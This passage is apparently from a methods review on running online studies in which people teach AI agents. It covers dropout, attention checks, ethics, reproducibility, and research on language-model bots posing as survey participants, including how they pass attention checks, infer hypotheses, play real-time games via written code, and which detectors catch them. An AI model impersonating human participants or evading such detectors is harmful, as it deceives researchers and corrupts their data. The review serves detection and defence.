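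Prolific has its own participants, so this result is good for its business. Prolific also funded the study and employs two of its authors, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) argues that researchers should control quality themselves, because platforms serve many industries and have their own interests.

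### Who leaves, and who stops paying attention?

Online participants can close the browser at any time if they get frustrated. If a researcher assigns 50 people to action advice and 50 to good-or-bad feedback, more people may quit the more frustrating method, which would distort the comparison.

| | Advice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 45 | 30 |
| Successful agents among those who finished | 27 (60%) | 21 (70%) |
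| Success rate if everyone who left would have failed | 54% | 42% |
| Success rate if everyone who left would have succeeded | 64% | 82% |

Feedback looks better than advice among participants who finished, but advice is better if those who left would have failed. Readers can work this out only if the researcher reports how many people started and finished in each group. Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by testing every agent in the state its teacher left it, provided the server saved the unfinished agents.

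Not everyone who disappears has chosen to leave, so the log should distinguish a lost connection from a closed page.

Slow connections can bias comparisons between groups of participants. Random assignment spreads them evenly across teaching methods, but they may still be more common in some countries or income groups. If feedback from one country reaches the agent 0.3 seconds late, agents taught there may learn less, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that people there are worse teachers. Platforms can hide some of the delay, but researchers should also record it for each participant and check whether it explains any difference between groups.

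Inattention is probably more common than either problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman, who has studied the question for more than ten years, blames careless people for most bad data. Sulik says many surveys are frustrating and boring. Long teaching sessions can be boring too, so making the task shorter and more interesting may improve the data more than adding another check.

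Researchers can hide checks among the ordinary questions, such as a pair of clips in which one agent reaches the goal and the other drives into a wall. Someone who chooses at random has a 3% chance of passing all five of five checks, but a careful person who slips on 5% of questions would fail at least one 23% of the time. If researchers use ten checks and allow two mistakes, about 5% of random choosers and 99% of careful people would pass.

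### Can a language model take part?

Attention checks no longer show that a participant is human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that answers surveys as an invented person with a particular age, income and education. It keeps a record of its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

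In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities and compares behaviour across studies. They also distinguish autonomous programs from people who ask a chatbot for help. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies.

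Estimates of how many participants are programs vary widely. Gordon and colleagues attributed 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk to programs, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. These responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people at home may fail such tests more often than people in a laboratory, so the higher figures probably overstate the share of programs.

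The best evidence on participants' use of chatbots comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these. Self-reports would have been a poor guide to who had ever used it. In a separate survey, only 11% said they had used AI on a study, but 68% of the observed workers had done so. The observed workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, but so did about 63% of those surveyed, so heavier use is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

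The 1% figure covers all kinds of study, but Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported AI use at nearly a third in text-heavy tasks. Teaching an agent usually involves little text, but Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and teaching sessions are often both. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. People who rate or compare clips give this kind of answer. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories and most of the workers also used other AI services.

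In a study of how people teach, answers written by a language model are unlabelled data from a simulated teacher. If these answers are the same under both teaching methods, they reduce the measured difference between the methods. If they made up 16% of each group, a true difference of d = 0.5 would shrink to 0.42, and the study would need about 91 participants per group instead of 64. At 1%, it would need only one or two more per group. But a language model could also infer the hypothesis and produce answers that fit it, which could make the difference look larger, and a bigger sample wouldn't correct that.

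### Which countermeasures work?

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. No single check caught all nine, but their results show that three together would have caught every run:

- An instruction hidden from people but present in the page's code caught five agents.
- Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visitor seems, caught two others.
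- A record of attempts to paste text caught the remaining two.

The researchers hadn't tuned the agents to avoid these checks, and someone who read the paper could probably do so. Some people also paste text, so pasting alone is weak evidence against a participant.

Cost is no longer much of a barrier to using AI agents to complete surveys. Human participants received £0.75 for this survey, while the agents cost between four cents and $1.81 per run in usage fees, or only electricity if the model ran on the user's own computer. However, all nine agents' written answers differed clearly from people's. A teaching study could therefore ask participants to explain a few of their judgements in writing, even if the algorithm needs only key presses.

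Prolific's own check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents in a test and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch. With samples this size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test the check. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities in data from Prolific and argues that researchers can't rely on even reputable platforms to verify who takes part.

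Response times can help detect bots, but they are easy to misread. Other researchers suggested that unusual times in their data might come from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (Chetverikov, 2026) compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. *Of Bots and Men* (Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues) got better results by combining response times with accuracy and the effects of particular words in a reading task. Its classifier separated people from AI agents perfectly, and still caught 90% of the agents after the researchers told them to imitate human patterns on every measure the classifier used.

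### Does playing a live game show that someone is human?

Until recently, a fast and unfamiliar game would have been a reasonable test of whether a participant was human. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive (2026)*, published in February, lists online games among the tasks that ChatGPT's agent didn't perform as people do. A language model takes several seconds to choose each action, and the game changes in that time.

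Models can now get around this by writing a small program to play for them. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let a model write code that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds, and tested this approach on 120 browser games. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested models on 100 harder minigames, such as typing a code on a rotating keyboard.

| Games and model | Can it write code to play? | Success when the game waits | Success in real time |
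|---|---|---|---|
| 120 browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| 120 browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 73.1% | 68.6% |
| 100 minigames, GPT-6 Astra | No | 75% | 9% |
| 100 minigames, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Not reported | 31% |

Winning a simple browser game is therefore weak evidence that a participant is human. This is an inference, because both papers measure how well models play, not whether they could pass as participants. In the browser-game tests, models also had just over half an hour to play and could restart after each loss, so a model might eventually win but behave quite unlike a person before then.

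Teaching an agent may be even easier to fake than playing, since a program only has to press "good" or "bad" from time to time. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive AI models take part in ten online psychology experiments. Only 167 of the models' 400 sessions passed all the checks for completion, whereas a program that pressed random keys finished every time, so a complete record is weak evidence of genuine participation. A more informative check would be whether a participant's feedback follows the agent's actions more closely than random key presses do.

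The models also matched people's typical preferences more often than their typical skills. In moral dilemmas, for instance, the models favoured saving more lives in every session with enough data. A researcher who collects preferences between clips therefore can't identify models by looking for unusual preferences.

How participants move the mouse may be a better clue to whether they are human. *FP-Agent (2026)* reports that typing, scrolling and mouse movements reliably separated seven browsing agents from people. GUIDE's teachers moved a mouse throughout the lesson, so a similar study would already have a record of mouse movements, though nobody seems to have tested this method on teaching data. A small group of participants who teach under supervision would provide a useful comparison.

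### Can filtering remove real disagreement?

Researchers who collect labels also have to decide what counts as a mistake. For Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues used examples with explanations and test questions to bring workers' labels closer to those of experts. They also gave workers standards for judging, checked labels as the work went on, and rewrote the task description when they saw common problems.

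On the left-turn driving task, agreement with the experts rose when workers saw the examples, and rose further, to 98%, when the researchers also filtered the labels.

That figure can't show how much of the improvement came from removing mistakes and how much from removing people who disagreed with the experts. Suppose 70 annotators prefer a faster car and 30 prefer a more cautious one, while the experts prefer speed. If four of the ten test questions pit speed against caution and the pass mark is 80%, all 30 cautious annotators will score 60% and fail. The remaining data will make it look as if everyone prefers speed.

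This example is hypothetical, but the filter was meant to bring the workers' judgments closer to the experts'. Yuan and colleagues report that agents trained on the workers' labels drove more conservatively and followed the rules more closely, which they consider consistent with what people want. The workers had been given standards for judging, so the agents' caution may have come partly from whoever wrote those standards.

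A safer filter would use only test questions whose answer almost anyone would accept, such as whether a crash or a safe turn is better. Researchers should also keep the discarded labels and report how the results change when those labels are included.

### What are participants owed?

At most universities, an ethics committee reviews a study before recruitment begins. Participants then have to give informed consent, which in a teaching study should cover what their feedback will train, what the software records and who will see the data. They should be able to stop at any time.

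Consent to one use doesn't cover every later use. Sehgal and colleagues worked with people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to another study, but still had to ask for their Prolific records. Of 767 people, 425 provided them.

GUIDE paid its teachers $20 a session. At that rate, an experiment with 500 teachers would cost $10,000 before platform fees. Whether $20 is fair depends on how long the session lasts, including the instructions, the tests and any waiting. Rilla and colleagues paid £9 an hour. Some researchers add a bonus for good results, as Loftin and colleagues did on Mechanical Turk. This encourages effort, but it also partly rewards luck, because an agent can fail by chance.

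Refusing to pay suspected cheats can punish honest people. One version of the classifier by Link and colleagues, trained only on data from people, caught every AI agent, but only 35% of the participants it flagged were AI. But paying everyone removes a deterrent. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions in 60 submissions with a payment decision, and that researchers had paid for all of them. Researchers need less certainty to leave doubtful data out of the analysis than to withhold someone's wages. Rilla and colleagues asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that an honest answer wouldn't affect their pay.

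**Deception.** In the Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, 30 people thought they were critiquing a recording, but their key presses were training the agent. The usual defence of deception, according to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, is that some studies wouldn't be valid without it. That defence is fairly strong here because the experiment studied the effect of what people believed, and the risk to them was small. But people may object to unknowingly training a system, especially one with a use outside the laboratory. Researchers should explain the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. Online participants who close the page early will miss the explanation, so researchers should also send it as a message.

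Fatigue may harm teachers and worsen their feedback. Agents designed to misbehave, as in another of the Tetris experiments, may add to the strain. Researchers should tell participants how long a session will last, offer breaks, and pay people for the time they worked even if they stop early. Scheduling breaks at the same points for everyone makes them less likely to distort a comparison between methods.

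Platforms such as CREW can record participants' voices and bodily signals. Removing a participant's name doesn't make a voice recording anonymous, and a recording of their heartbeat may reveal an illness. A careful laboratory would record only what it needs to answer its research question, store names separately, set a date for deleting the raw data and ask for separate consent before sharing it. It can often publish a summary instead of the recordings, such as whether a teacher was looking at the agent when it made a mistake.

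Checks for AI raise similar privacy concerns because they may involve identity documents or detailed typing records. *FP-Agent* used a separate website for its human participants, which disabled scripts that collected identifying information and replaced internet addresses with scrambled codes.

### What must survive the study?

To repeat a teaching experiment, another laboratory needs the exact instructions, the interface, the code for the agent and the environment, and the versions of all software used. To check the original results, it also needs a timestamped log of what each participant saw and did.

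A random seed can reproduce an agent's choices but not a teacher's. If the log records each piece of feedback and the step at which it reached the algorithm, another researcher can give the same feedback to the same starting agent and see whether it learns the same policy. NiceWebRL, the platform by Carvalho and colleagues, helps by saving the state of the environment's random-number generator at every interaction. If the agent learns during the session, the researcher also has to save the agent's starting values and random-number state. Small differences between graphics cards can still change the result, so it is worth saving copies of the agent at several points in the session.

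Fernandez and colleagues set a good example of openness. They published a numbered version of their tasks and scoring code, recorded the seed for each session, and released files from which anyone can recalculate their results. In the dispute over AI in surveys, by contrast, readers can't verify either side's results. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood withheld his code, while Westwood complains that Prolific won't let outsiders test its check. Westwood and Prolific may both have good reasons, since publishing the code or the check could help cheats.

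Published code may also stop working. If Amazon changes its service, for example, someone will have to rewrite the HIPPO Gym code that starts a server for each participant. Experiments that run entirely in the browser are easier to preserve. In *CogArena*, the page controls the pictures, timing and random assignment, while the server only stores and scores the results.

Commercial language models are harder to replace, because a company can withdraw one and nobody else has a copy. Using a newer version may change the experiment. In the simulated kitchen described by Zheng and colleagues, switching from one version of Gemini to the next nearly doubled an assistant's success rate. Researchers who need an exact repeat should use a model they can download and store. If they use a commercial model, they should save every message to and from it so that others can reanalyse the original sessions,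 although this won't let them run new ones.

A laboratory can package the code with all the software it depends on, deposit the package in a public archive, and add a video of a complete session in case the code stops working. Before the laboratory publishes, someone outside the project should try to run a session from the archive on a computer that can't reach the laboratory's servers.
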